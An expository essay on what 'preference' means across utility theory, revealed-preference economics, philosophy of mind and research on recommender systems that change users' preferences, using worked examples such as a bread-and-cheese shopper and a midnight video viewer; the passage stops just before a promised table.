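# What counts as a preference: choice, liking, belief and mood, and the vagueness of the term

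## What utility theory means by preference, and what else the word is used for

In everyday speech, a preference is a greater liking for one thing than for another, or a readiness to pick it when both are on offer. Economists, decision theorists, philosophers and psychologists each give the word a technical meaning. Computer scientists now use it too, mainly in work on recommender systems, the programs that select which videos, songs or products to show a user. These technical meanings overlap but differ. In utility theory, which uses numbers to describe choice, a preference is one agent's ranking of alternatives. Psychologists often use the word for liking or disliking a single object. Designers of recommender systems may infer a ranking, a liking or something else from what users do or say.

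According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "an agent prefers X to Y". It is an evaluation because it concerns what is better or worse rather than what is the case. It is subjective because it belongs to a person or a group. It is also comparative, unlike a desire, which has only one object. Someone can desire a cup of tea without comparing it with anything, but a preference for tea is always for tea over something else. A person can also prefer one thing to another without desiring either, as a dental patient might prefer a filling to an extraction.

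Some philosophers nevertheless explain preference in terms of desire. On their view, preferring tea to coffee is just desiring tea more strongly than coffee. An advantage of this account is that a few desires can explain many preferences, since ten desires of different strengths determine forty-five pairwise preferences. Critics reply that people can usually tell which of two things they prefer much more easily than they can tell how strongly they desire either one. They think this suggests that preference may be more basic than strength of desire.

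### The preference relation

Utility theorists begin with a set of alternatives and normally require that the alternatives exclude one another. Without that requirement, even a simple preference is ambiguous. If a man says he would prefer a dog to a cat, he may mean that he would rather have only a dog than only a cat. If he already owns a cat, he may mean that he would rather have both animals than the cat alone. Having him rank "dog only", "cat only", "both" and "neither" removes the ambiguity.

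The basic relation is weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Two more relations follow from it by definition:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: the agent weakly prefers A to B and does not weakly prefer B to A.
- Indifference, A ~ B: the agent weakly prefers A to B and also B to A.

It follows that nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A in the same ranking.

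Most of the theory rests on two axioms. Completeness requires that for any two alternatives A and B, A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both. An agent may be indifferent between two alternatives but may not lack a ranking of them. Many philosophers think real people fail to meet this requirement. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A well-known series of cases challenges transitivity, even though the assumption looks harmless. It uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later cup with one more grain than the cup before, up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might well be indifferent between each cup and the next. Transitivity then requires the drinker to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but someone who takes coffee unsweetened prefers the first.

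The usual defence of the axiom is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging ten cents each time. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying some amount for each swap whatever has happened before, but a collector who noticed the pattern would presumably stop.

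The philosopher Donald Davidson defended transitivity differently, by comparing preference with length. He argued that if "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring length with numbers could mean, and that the same is true of "preferred to". If he is right, the stamp collector has no preferences among the three stamps, only dispositions to swap them. If transitivity is instead a standard of rationality, she does have preferences, but they are irrational.

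### What the numbers mean

A utility function assigns a number to each alternative so that u(A) is at least as large as u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. If a traveller ranks the train above the coach and the coach above the car, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking. So do their squares, 9, 4 and 1, and so do 100, 2 and −7. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any rescaling that preserves it also represents her ranking.

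The British economists Hicks and Allen pointed out in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* (1934) that successive positions on a scale of preferences could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing in a person's behaviour could show that one series was right and the other wrong. Utility that gives only the order of a person's preferences is called ordinal.

Many statements about how much the traveller likes each option therefore have no meaning on an ordinal scale. We can't say she likes the train "three times as much" as the car, since the second set of numbers would make it nine times. Nor can we say whether the step from coach to train is bigger than the step from car to coach. The two steps are equal with 3, 2 and 1, but the step from coach to train is bigger with 9, 4 and 1 and much smaller with 10, 9 and 1.

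When the set of alternatives is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function gives each alternative the number of alternatives, including itself, that the agent ranks no higher than it. The train gets 3, the coach 2 and the car 1. A ranking that violates either axiom has no utility function, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. With infinitely many alternatives, the two axioms may not be enough. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954, about an agent for whom the smallest gain in one respect outweighs any loss in another.

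To say anything about the size of the steps, a theorist needs more information from the agent, and lotteries supply it. Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Offer the traveller a choice between the coach for certain and a ticket that gives her the train with probability p and the car with probability 1 − p. If p is close to 1 she will take the ticket, and if p is close to 0 she will take the coach. Somewhere in between she is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = 0.8. Set the utility of the train at 1 and of the car at 0. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so

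u(coach) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The step from coach to train is now 0.2 and the step from car to coach is 0.8, four times as large. The theorist can no longer square the numbers, because that would put the coach at 0.64 and wrongly predict that the traveller is indifferent between the coach and the ticket when the ticket offers the train with probability 0.64. The theorist can only move the zero point and change the size of the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

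This extra precision requires the traveller's preferences over lotteries to satisfy further axioms. There has to be a probability at which she is indifferent, for instance, and combining two options with the same chance of some third outcome must not reverse her ranking of them. The 0.8 comes from her willingness to gamble, which depends partly on how she feels about risk, so it should not be read as an amount of enjoyment. The theory takes her preferences as given and constructs the utilities to fit them.

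### From pleasure to choice

Economists at first explained preference by utility instead. Utility meant pleasure or satisfaction, and a person preferred X to Y because X yielded more of it. Moscati's *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (2005) begins with William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras in the 1870s. Jevons treated utility as a quantity that grows by less with each further unit of a good, although he acknowledged that nobody could measure it. By the 1890s the lack of a measure had become an embarrassment. Irving Fisher tried to derive one from people's purchases, but his method worked only if the utility of each good did not depend on how much the person had of any other good, which is false of bread and butter, for example.

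According to Moscati, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave up the search in two ways after 1900. In a 1900 paper he proposed to base the theory of demand on observable choices alone. In his 1906 *Manual of Political Economy* he kept utility but treated it as an index of rank. Hicks and Allen regarded this as Pareto's most important contribution. They stressed that it rested on a demonstration that we can work out a person's scale of preferences from the quantity of utility they get from each bundle of goods, but can't work out those quantities from the scale, because too many different utility functions fit it.

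Pareto's move did not obviously remove the mind from economics. Historians disagree about Hicks and Allen's joint paper. Moscati places it on the behaviourist side, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups it with work that still treated preferences as real mental evaluations behind purposeful action. The paper gives some support to each reading, since it starts from an individual's "system of wants" and then appeals to observable conduct to settle how much anyone can know about it.

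In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start again by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and to define preference by choice. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she has revealed a preference for apples over pears, and the economist need not ask what she thought or felt. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, his practical aim was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better or worse off. Timponelli (2021), in *From Pareto to Bridgman*, reads the proposal as a reaction against Pareto's school, whose theory Samuelson thought still depended on assumptions that nobody could verify.

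The Bridgman in that title is Percy Bridgman, the Harvard physicist who made operational definitions famous. An operational definition fixes a concept by the procedure used to measure it. This mattered in his own laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. All the existing gauges failed, so he had to ask what a claim about pressure meant when no instrument could check it.

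Bridgman's main example was length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). A surveyor measures a wall with a stick, while an astronomer measures the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light there and back. Bridgman held in 1927 that two different procedures define two different concepts, and that strictly speaking each should have its own name. He allowed scientists to keep one name for convenience, provided the procedures gave the same result wherever both could be applied.

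Samuelson's definition has this form. He redefined utility operationally as revealed preference, as Cohen (1995) describes in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*. Few people defend the strict version today, and philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism as an extreme position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow Samuelson in eliminating mental states, and he may have changed his mind later. The name "revealed preference" survived and came to cover more than he had proposed. *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) identifies several distinct theories under that name, which share some features but differ sharply.

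Researchers often ask people what they prefer instead of observing their choices, and the answer is a stated preference. Both methods have weaknesses. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people may misreport their preferences, that the wording of a question may influence the answer, and that what people do depends on which options they have. By Bridgman's standard, revealed and stated preference are two concepts, and they may share a name only as long as they agree. When a person says one thing and does another, his standard gives no reason to treat either as the true measure of the other.

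Ashton and Franklin also call the economist's definition operational, but in a milder sense than Bridgman's. For them, an operational definition stands in for a concept that nobody can measure directly. A choice is then evidence of a preference, and that evidence can mislead. It can't mislead in Bridgman's sense, because there the preference is nothing more than the choice.

### The other uses of the word

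Ashton and Franklin's complaint is about what lies behind the choice. Writing about recommender systems that change people's preferences while learning them, they called the term "unconscionably vague". They wrote that, besides an ordering of alternatives, it sometimes covers a person's beliefs about the world, their hedonic state or mood, and their psychometric attributes. They gave no examples, but examples are easy to supply.

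In the sense already described, a preference is an ordering. A commuter who ranks the train above the bus has a preference in this sense, whether or not she is travelling today.

A shopper might buy brown eggs instead of white ones because he believes they are more nutritious. The supermarket's records will show a preference for brown eggs, but this mostly reflects his belief about nutrition. He does not care about the colour of the shell, and if he learned that the two kinds are equally nutritious, he would buy whichever was cheaper.

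A hedonic state is how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels at a given moment, and a mood is a temporary feeling with no particular object. A listener who feels low one Sunday may play only slow, sad songs. If her music service lists her on Monday as someone who prefers sad music, it wrongly records a temporary state as a lasting taste.

Psychometric attributes are characteristics that psychologists measure with tests, such as extraversion. An employer might see that an applicant scored high on extraversion and note that she "prefers working in a team". That may well be true, but the test measured a general trait. She did not compare any options, so her score doesn't establish how she would rank two actual jobs.

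These cases behave differently over time. A single fact may change what the shopper buys, the listener's mood will probably lift by midweek, and the applicant's extraversion may last for decades. Anyone trying to predict, satisfy or protect "preferences" will do different things depending on which of these the word refers to.

Ashton and Franklin give their list in one sentence and do not survey how researchers use the word, so the list does not show how common each usage is, though it does come from two people who work in the field. They add that discussions of preference manipulation are often also about manipulating beliefs. They consider a finer set of definitions desirable but leave it to future work. They adopt a very broad definition that counts any mental process that brings about liking or disliking as a preference, and they judge the vagueness tolerable for now.

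That may be a fair judgment for their purpose. They want recommender systems to find out how users feel about having their preferences changed, and they can argue for that without classifying every preference. The vagueness is harder to accept once a system has to act on users' answers. Telling the shopper the truth about eggs and training him by repetition to like brown shells would both count as changing his preferences, but he would probably welcome the first and resent the second.

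### The midnight viewer

The different senses can all apply to one person, as in this invented case. A student opens a video app at midnight and watches short clips for an hour instead of sleeping. That morning she had said she would rather sleep. When she started watching, she would have rated her enjoyment at 8 out of 10, but by the end of the hour it had dropped to 3. She was stressed, and she wrongly believed the clips would help her pass an exam.

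An economist who infers preference from choice will say that she preferred the clips, since she could have slept and didn't. An interviewer who had spoken to her in the morning would have recorded that she preferred sleep. She cannot rank the clips strictly above sleep and sleep strictly above the clips in a single preference relation, but she may have had one ranking in the morning and another at midnight, and neither completeness nor transitivity determines which of them counts. The two rankings may not even concern the same alternatives. In the morning she may have been thinking of clips as a way to pass the time, and at midnight she regarded them as revision.

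Her enjoyment is no easier to interpret. A score of 8 suggests that she liked the clips, and a score of 3 suggests that she had largely stopped liking them, yet she kept watching. If she had been calm, or had known that the clips were useless for the exam, she might have been asleep by five past twelve. It is therefore unclear whether she preferred the clips or sleep.

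## Preference as a pattern of choice and preference as a mental evaluation

Many economists take the formula A ≽ B to describe a pattern in what an agent chooses or would choose, while many philosophers take it to describe a state of mind that helps cause the choice. Both camps use the same axioms and can often account for the same purchases, so they argue mainly about whether a theory of preference has to explain choices as well as summarise them.

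The reading of preference as choice goes back to Samuelson. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) separates the tools of revealed preference theory from two claims that often accompany them. The tools let an economist work out a utility function from recorded choices and use it to predict new ones. The first claim is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The second concerns what preferences are, and holds that when an economist says someone prefers X to Y, this means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. An economist can use the tools and reject both claims. She can also accept the second claim and still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning something about her own mind, because the claim covers only the technical use of the word in economics.

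### The weak axiom

A theory that starts from choices needs a consistency test based only on choices. In 1938 Samuelson proposed what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she must not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A. In symbols, p·A is the cost of A at prices p. If she buys A at prices p when p·B ≤ p·A, and buys B on another occasion at prices q, the axiom requires that q·A > q·B.

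Suppose she buys only bread and cheese. Bundle A is 4 loaves and 1 cheese, written (4,1), and bundle B is 2 loaves and 2 cheeses, written (2,2). On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and she buys A. The last two rows show two ways she might later come to buy B.

| Prices (loaf, cheese) | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys | Consistent with Monday? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2), Monday | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 | A | |
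| (1,3) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 | B | No |
| (2,1) | 8 + 1 = 9 | 4 + 2 = 6 | B | Yes |

At prices (1,3) she spends 8 on B when A would have cost only 7. This violates the axiom, because on Monday she passed over B for A. At prices (2,1) she spends 6 on B, and A would have cost 9. This purchase does not conflict with Monday's, because she may still prefer A and have too little money for it.

She might defend the purchase at (1,3) by saying that she likes A and B equally. That defence fails if she always prefers more food to less. With 8 to spend, she could have bought 5 loaves and 1 cheese, which is A with an extra loaf. If she prefers that bundle to A, and likes A as much as B, then she also prefers it to B and should have bought it.

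The axiom also applies to menus without prices, where a person may find several options acceptable. If she accepts X from a menu that includes Y, then whenever she accepts Y from a menu that includes X, she must accept X too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits this into two simpler rules. The first is that removing options she would have rejected must not change what she picks. The second is that if she finds two options equally acceptable on a short menu, she must accept both or neither when the menu gets longer. To illustrate the second rule, suppose some friends can't decide between two restaurants within walking distance, and then discover that they have a car. They may now drive somewhere better, but the car should give them no reason to favour one of the two nearby restaurants over the other.

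The weak axiom compares options two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle in which a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles. With this axiom, Beck explains, Houthakker showed that revealed preference theory and ordinal utility theory have the same implications for consumer demand. This encouraged economists who wanted to do without mental states, since it seemed they would lose no predictions. It also means that shopping data of this kind can't settle whether preferences are patterns of choice or mental evaluations.

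### The case for stopping at choices

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) give the most uncompromising recent defence of the choice reading in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in that defence. The first is that economists should test their theories only against people's choices. The second is that an economic theory means no more than what it implies about choices, so two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. The third is that a theory should describe an agent's choices as maximising some quantity.

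If this is right, economists do not have to wait for psychologists' findings. If a psychologist found that shoppers get no pleasure from cheese, an economist's forecast of cheese sales would be just as good as before, because the economist made no claim about pleasure. Choices are also public. Anyone can check a till receipt, and an economist who identifies preferences with choices does not have to make the riskier inference from the receipt to what is in the shopper's mind.

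The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends a milder position. Thoma accepts that economists must pay some attention to how agents see their options, but she still treats preference itself as a pattern of choice. According to Beck, she argues that putting the causes of choice in a "black box" keeps economics clearly separate from psychology and neuroscience, spares economists from relying on psychological theories that may turn out to be false, and lets them apply one theory to agents who make decisions in very different ways. For example, someone who wants to know how a tax will affect beer sales may not need to know which drinkers deliberate and which buy from habit.

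The evaluation reading can have these advantages too. Many philosophers are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what causes it and what it brings about. A functionalist can say that a beer drinker has a mental preference for beer without describing how it works in the brain. Beck therefore argues that being able to treat the brain's workings as a black box is no reason to favour the choice reading. He adds that a safer inference from choices to preferences is of little use if preferences, understood as patterns of choice, can't explain anything.

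Dietrich and List argue against restricting the evidence to choices. Sciences acquire new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, and they see no reason why economics should be an exception. A theory also doesn't have to be about its evidence. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about the societies that used them. Economists may decide to work only with choices, but that doesn't show that nothing lies behind the choices. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already uses other evidence, because the theory has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. If this is correct, it is a more damaging objection to the restriction.

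Someone who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade may still prefer the toast. A theory that counts only actual choices can't account for this preference, so Thoma also counts choices that the person would make. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the evaluation reading, replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction and not a choice. If the prediction is true now, it must be true because the person is now disposed to take the toast if she believes that both are on offer. Hausman counts that disposition as a mental preference. The choice reading seems to need such dispositions too, so the two sides are left disagreeing about whether they are mental.

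### The last apple

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, challenged the consistency rules with the example of a dinner guest. When the fruit bowl reaches her with one apple in it, she takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. She chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second, which violates the weak axiom even though she is behaving sensibly. Dietrich and List describe a version in which the guest always eats something. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, she takes the medium one, but if the large one is gone, she takes the small one.

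Such cases can arise from new information as well as from good manners. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for a cup of tea instead of going home. On his next visit the friend offers him tea or cocaine, and he leaves in a hurry. Adding an option he did not want should have made no difference to his choice, but he learned something from the offer about the friend and about what staying for tea might involve.

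Sen had already argued more broadly in 1977 that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing something they believe will leave them worse off than another option would. An official who refuses a bribe may know that she would be happier with the money, so an economist can't infer from her choice which option is better for her. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, adds that commitments tend to make people insensitive to costs and benefits. But if the official would refuse a thousand dollars and accept a million, choice theory can still describe her as weighing honesty against money. Only someone who would refuse any sum falls strictly outside the theory.

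Defenders of the weak axiom reply that Sen describes the options in the apple case too coarsely, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving another behind. The guest prefers taking an apple and leaving another to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. This single ranking fits her choices from both bowls, so under this description they don't violate the axiom.

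It is hard to know where to stop redescribing options. Someone could make the bread shopper's choices consistent by saying that she ranks "A on Monday" above "B on Monday" and "B on Tuesday" above "A on Tuesday". The stamp collector whose choices go in a circle might likewise have different preferences depending on which stamp she is holding. If a theorist may treat every option as new each time it comes up, no two choices can conflict, so the axiom excludes no pattern of choice. The theory also stops predicting anything, because nobody ever faces the same option twice.

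The apple case is better than that, because being the last one is a feature that comes up in other choices. If it explains what the guest does, she should also leave the last pear and the last biscuit, but take one when there are two. If she takes the last biscuit, that counts against the explanation. Redescription therefore leaves the theory with some content, provided the theorist uses the same features in later cases and accepts the results.

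This still does not tell us which features to include. Beck reports Thoma's rule, which is to include any feature the agent perceives if, in some situation, her choice would depend on whether she believed it was present. The rule works well for the last apple but, taken literally, seems to apply to prices too. When the shopper switched from A to B at prices (1,3), she could afford both, and the change in price was the only difference. Her two purchases could mean that she was inconsistent, or that she enjoys cheese more when it is expensive, in which case "expensive cheese" is a separate option and she did nothing wrong.

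An economist would normally call her inconsistent, but that judgment rests on an assumption about her motives, that she cares about the cheese and not about its price. Beck makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that Thoma's rule picks out the features that the agent's preferences respond to, and so relies on information about preferences without calling it that. Thoma could answer that further choices would supply this information, and sometimes they would. If the guest takes the last apple when nobody is looking, she was probably protecting her reputation and not following a rule of politeness. But Dietrich and List seem right that asking her would often be easier and no less scientific.

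### Total comparative evaluations

Hausman defends the evaluation reading by looking at how economists use preferences, which he thinks is more revealing than what they say about them. He concludes that they treat a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation". This is close to the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Hausman calls a preference subjective because it ranks the alternatives as the person understands them, and an evaluation because it influences what she chooses.

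A ranking is "total" when it takes account of everything the person considers relevant. If a woman ranks two holidays only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much good each would do her elderly uncle, her ranking is partial. A total ranking can still be a poor one. She may have forgotten something important or decided on a whim, and she may change her mind tomorrow.

Hausman argues that preferences have to be total because economists assume that a person's preferences, together with her beliefs and the options she has, determine her choices. If her preferences left out a moral commitment that affected her behaviour, they would not determine her choices. The official who refuses the bribe therefore prefers to refuse it, all things considered. This view deals with Sen's commitments by counting them as part of a person's preferences, and it breaks the link between preference and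 self-interest that Sen was also worried about. A voter can prefer that one party win an election even if she rightly believes that she would be better off under the other.

Hausman also uses voting to argue against the choice reading. An ordinary voter doesn't choose who wins, but her preference about who wins explains her vote. Similarly, to work out my best first move in game theory, I must know how I rank outcomes that will depend on your reply, even though I will never choose among them myself. The choice reading also makes some explanations circular. An economist may say that a diner ordered the vegetarian dish because she preferred it, but this doesn't explain her order if her preference is simply her choice.

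Hausman's own account is open to a similar complaint. If a total preference includes everything that affects a choice apart from beliefs and constraints, then it is almost true by definition that people choose what they prefer. Beck grants this but replies that economists seldom try to explain a single choice by one person. A utility function that accounts for a large set of choices rules out many ways the person might be making decisions, and so gives some evidence about what causes those choices. That seems a fair answer when the aim is to explain a demand curve, but it is less helpful for explaining why one person made a particular choice.

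Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because their best theories require them. Dietrich and List argue that our best theories of human decision-making likewise ascribe beliefs and desires to people. Since economics is a science like any other, they say, we should treat those mental states as real unless we have a special reason to doubt the theories. They call this view mentalism, and they distinguish the mind from the brain. If a cat appears in the kitchen when its owner is cooking, the best explanation is that it wants food and believes there is some there. If we show it food in the living room, we can predict that it will go there instead, which nobody could predict by tracing its nerve cells.

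The weakest step is inferring a mental state from a utility function. Economic theory needs an ordering of alternatives, but the mathematics does not determine whether that ordering is a mental evaluation or a pattern of choice. Economists also attribute preferences to households and firms, which have no minds in the ordinary sense.

### Angner's objection

The philosopher Erik Angner objected in 2018 that Hausman's definition demands far too much of people. Ranking every alternative by every relevant consideration would take an enormous calculation, and cognitive science gives little reason to think that anyone performs it. Angner argued that economists do not model such a process either. The economists who built the standard theory after the Second World War deliberately took preferences as a starting point, without explaining where they came from. He concluded that economists should not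 adopt Hausman's definition or any other.

Hausman answered in 2023 that he had never meant to describe how people form preferences, although he admitted that some of his wording suggested otherwise. Nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything. Even the choice between one and two scoops of ice cream depends on whether a person has just had a large dinner, is on a diet or is wearing an expensive suit. A ranking that held in every context would have to compare complete states of the world. Economists idealise, which does little harm when someone is choosing among a few cars and not much changes while she decides. Hausman accepted that the post-war economists avoided talk of mental states but thought their practice required it.

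This reply answers much of the objection. An "evaluation" now means only a ranking that influences choice, whether it comes from hard thought, a gut feeling or anything else. That makes Hausman's view easier to believe, but it also removes much of what made a preference sound like a judgment.

### One pattern, many causes

Guala thinks both readings are mistaken. On his view, a preference is a disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, including the agent's beliefs. People knew that salt is disposed to dissolve in water long before chemists could explain why. Similarly, we can know someone's preferences without knowing their causal basis, which is whatever in the agent produces the behaviour.

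The same preference can even have several causal bases in one person. Guala imagines Tony, who once fell ill after eating a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt nauseous. The second time, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. The third time, he refused out of habit. It is correct to say each time that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza, although a different process caused each refusal.

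Tony's three processes are all psychological, so a defender of the evaluation reading could accept the example. Guala therefore turns to agents of other kinds. Suppose a buyer ranks three cars, X, Y and Z, on three attributes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X | Y | Z |
| Speed | Z | X | Y |
| Price | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, she compares the cars in pairs and picks whichever wins on more attributes. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so her preferences are circular and violate transitivity. The same thing happens to a three-member university hiring committee that has to take majority votes on one pair of candidates at a time, if each member ranks the three candidates the way one of the attributes ranks the cars.

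The two circles need different remedies. The buyer might do better if someone presented the cars differently or gave her more time. The committee's circle would remain even if every member were as clear-headed as possible, because the voting rule produces it. Psychology explains the shape of the buyer's preferences but not much of the committee's. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". He also cites experiments on hermit crabs, which are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one when researchers give them electric shocks.

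A functionalist would reply that we may as well call a committee's disposition mental if it plays the right role. Guala answers that the word would then explain nothing, because no single science of the mental explains the preferences of people, crabs and committees. This part of the dispute is largely about how to use "mental", but the examples also show that two agents can have preferences with the same structure for reasons that have nothing in common. Hausman has accepted Guala's point about other agents. He now presents the evaluation reading as an account of human preferences only, and admits that it is less general than a theory that identifies preferences with choices.

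### Can the choice reading be revived?

Another of Thoma's arguments for the choice reading concerns how finely preferences divide up the options. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to distinguish coffee on a relaxed day from coffee before a meeting. Ordinary desires are less specific than this. On the relaxed morning, the woman presumably just thought that she liked coffee, and had no attitude about meetings. If nobody has such finely divided attitudes, Thoma argues, then the preferences of decision theory can't be mental states.

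Hausman replies that actual choices are no more finely divided. The woman chose coffee and then tea, and neither choice shows how she would behave with a sore throat. Beck replies that a preference need not be a conscious attitude. It could be the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on one day and tea on another, including parts that are inactive until she has a meeting. Suppose an economist observes her only on relaxed days and assigns her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. Beck points out that this function fits every observed choice but is wrong about the mechanism. The example is a problem for a theory that counts only actual choices, but Thoma also counts hypothetical ones, so she can say that the function is wrong because the woman would have chosen tea before a meeting.

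Beck has a stronger argument about causes. Some philosophers have suggested that preferences can explain choices even if they are patterns of choice, because one choice can cause another. They rely on a common test of causation: X causes Y if changing X, and nothing else that affects Y, would change Y. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea, and would also rather have a ticket that gives her coffee if a coin lands heads than one that gives her tea if it lands heads. Expected utility theory connects these two preferences. If somebody jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea, her first choice changes but she will still want the coffee ticket, so by this test the first choice does not cause the second. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever causes them both, for example by making her dislike coffee.

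A defender of the choice reading might object that a woman who picks up a cup because someone jogged her arm has not made a choice. But it is hard to explain why without mentioning what she wanted or intended. The defender could also say that changing her choice always involves changing whatever produces it. Beck replies that it would then be unclear how the position differs from functionalism. He concludes that economists can keep the tools of revealed preference theory but should combine them with other evidence. His conclusion seems the best supported for human beings, though it does not show that a preference must be anything like a conscious judgment.

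### What the student preferred

On the choice reading, the student who watched clips at midnight preferred the clips. One choice can't violate the weak axiom, and her remark that morning was not a choice between clips and sleep. But if she had set the app that morning to lock itself at midnight and then switched the lock off, she would have chosen sleep over clips in the morning and clips over sleep at night. A theorist could make these choices consistent by treating sleep as it looked in the morning and sleep as it looked under stress as different options. The student's ranking would then be consistent, but it wouldn't help the app's makers decide whether to keep the lock on.

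Hausman's reading gives the same answer about midnight. If she knew she could sleep and watched anyway, she did not, all things considered, prefer sleep at that moment. Her enjoyment fell, but enjoyment is only one consideration, and she may have kept watching because she thought she was revising. Her morning remark may have expressed a total ranking that later changed, or a partial one that considered only how tired she would be the next day. An interviewer could ask her which it was, and on this reading, unlike the choice reading, her answer would be evidence about her preference even if it did not help predict her next choice.

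Guala would say that she was disposed to watch clips when she was under stress and believed they would help her pass, and would then want to know what produced this disposition. If she was deliberately revising, she would probably go to bed once told that the clips were useless, but if she had opened the app out of habit, being told this might make no difference.

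## Preference as any process that produces liking or disliking

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference as any mental process "that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something". The process may be explicit, conscious and reflective, or implicit, unconscious and automatic. Ashton and Franklin later adopted this broad definition in their paper on recommender systems. It is nearly the opposite of Guala's approach, which separates a preference from whatever produces it.

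The definition is deliberately broad. Its four authors want researchers from several disciplines to study together how AI systems change people's preferences. They think each discipline has noticed something true about what a preference is, and they wanted the definition to include all of these insights.

### The wording

A process is something that happens, such as remembering a meal or recoiling from a smell. But a woman who ranks tea above coffee still ranks it that way when she is asleep, even though nothing about tea may be going on in her mind. *An Ontological Model of User Preferences* (2023) accounts for this more easily because it defines a preference as a disposition to tend towards certain choices when making decisions, and people keep their dispositions while they sleep. Franklin and colleagues write about mental states as well as processes, so it seems fair to read their definition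 as including lasting states.

The process produces a liking, which has one object, whereas a ranking needs at least two. The phrase "a sense of liking" also suggests a feeling. The wording therefore best fits an unconscious process that ends in a conscious liking. For example, a man may warm to a stranger because she resembles an old friend, without noticing the resemblance. Psychologists have tried to find out by experiment whether the liking itself can be unconscious.

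The two sets of adjectives don't always go together. Disgust at sour milk, for example, is both automatic and conscious. The definition is surely meant to include such cases, so the adjectives are best read as marking the ends of a range.

### From health behaviour to preference

Much of the definition's content comes from research on changing health behaviour. Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) wrote *The behaviour change wheel* to help people design programmes that, for example, get smokers to quit. They reviewed nineteen existing frameworks, found gaps in all of them, and built their own around a model called COM-B, in which capability, opportunity and motivation together generate behaviour. They based the model partly on American criminal law, where a prosecutor has to show that the accused had the means, opportunity and motive.

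Capability is a person's physical and psychological capacity to do something, including knowledge and skills. Opportunity is everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it. Motivation covers all the brain processes that "energize and direct behaviour". Reflective motivation consists of evaluations and plans, while automatic motivation consists of emotions and impulses that are innate or come from learned associations.

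Michie and colleagues apply the model to family doctors who seldom advise their patients to stop smoking. The doctors know how to give the advice and broadly think they should, so capability and reflective motivation are not the problem. But they get no emotional reward from giving it, nothing reminds them to do it, and they are short of time, so a training course would probably achieve little.

Franklin and colleagues adopt the motivation part of this model. They reason that motivation makes people like or dislike behaviours, so the mental states that make up motivation count as preferences. To identify those states, they use the Theoretical Domains Framework, a list of influences on behaviour that psychologists and health researchers compiled from 33 theories. In *Validation of the theoretical domains framework for use in behaviour change* (2012), Cane, O'Connor and Michie revised the list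 into fourteen domains, which three experts matched to the parts of COM-B with complete agreement.

The table shows the main things that count as preferences because they produce liking or disliking, using the example of a woman who runs before work.

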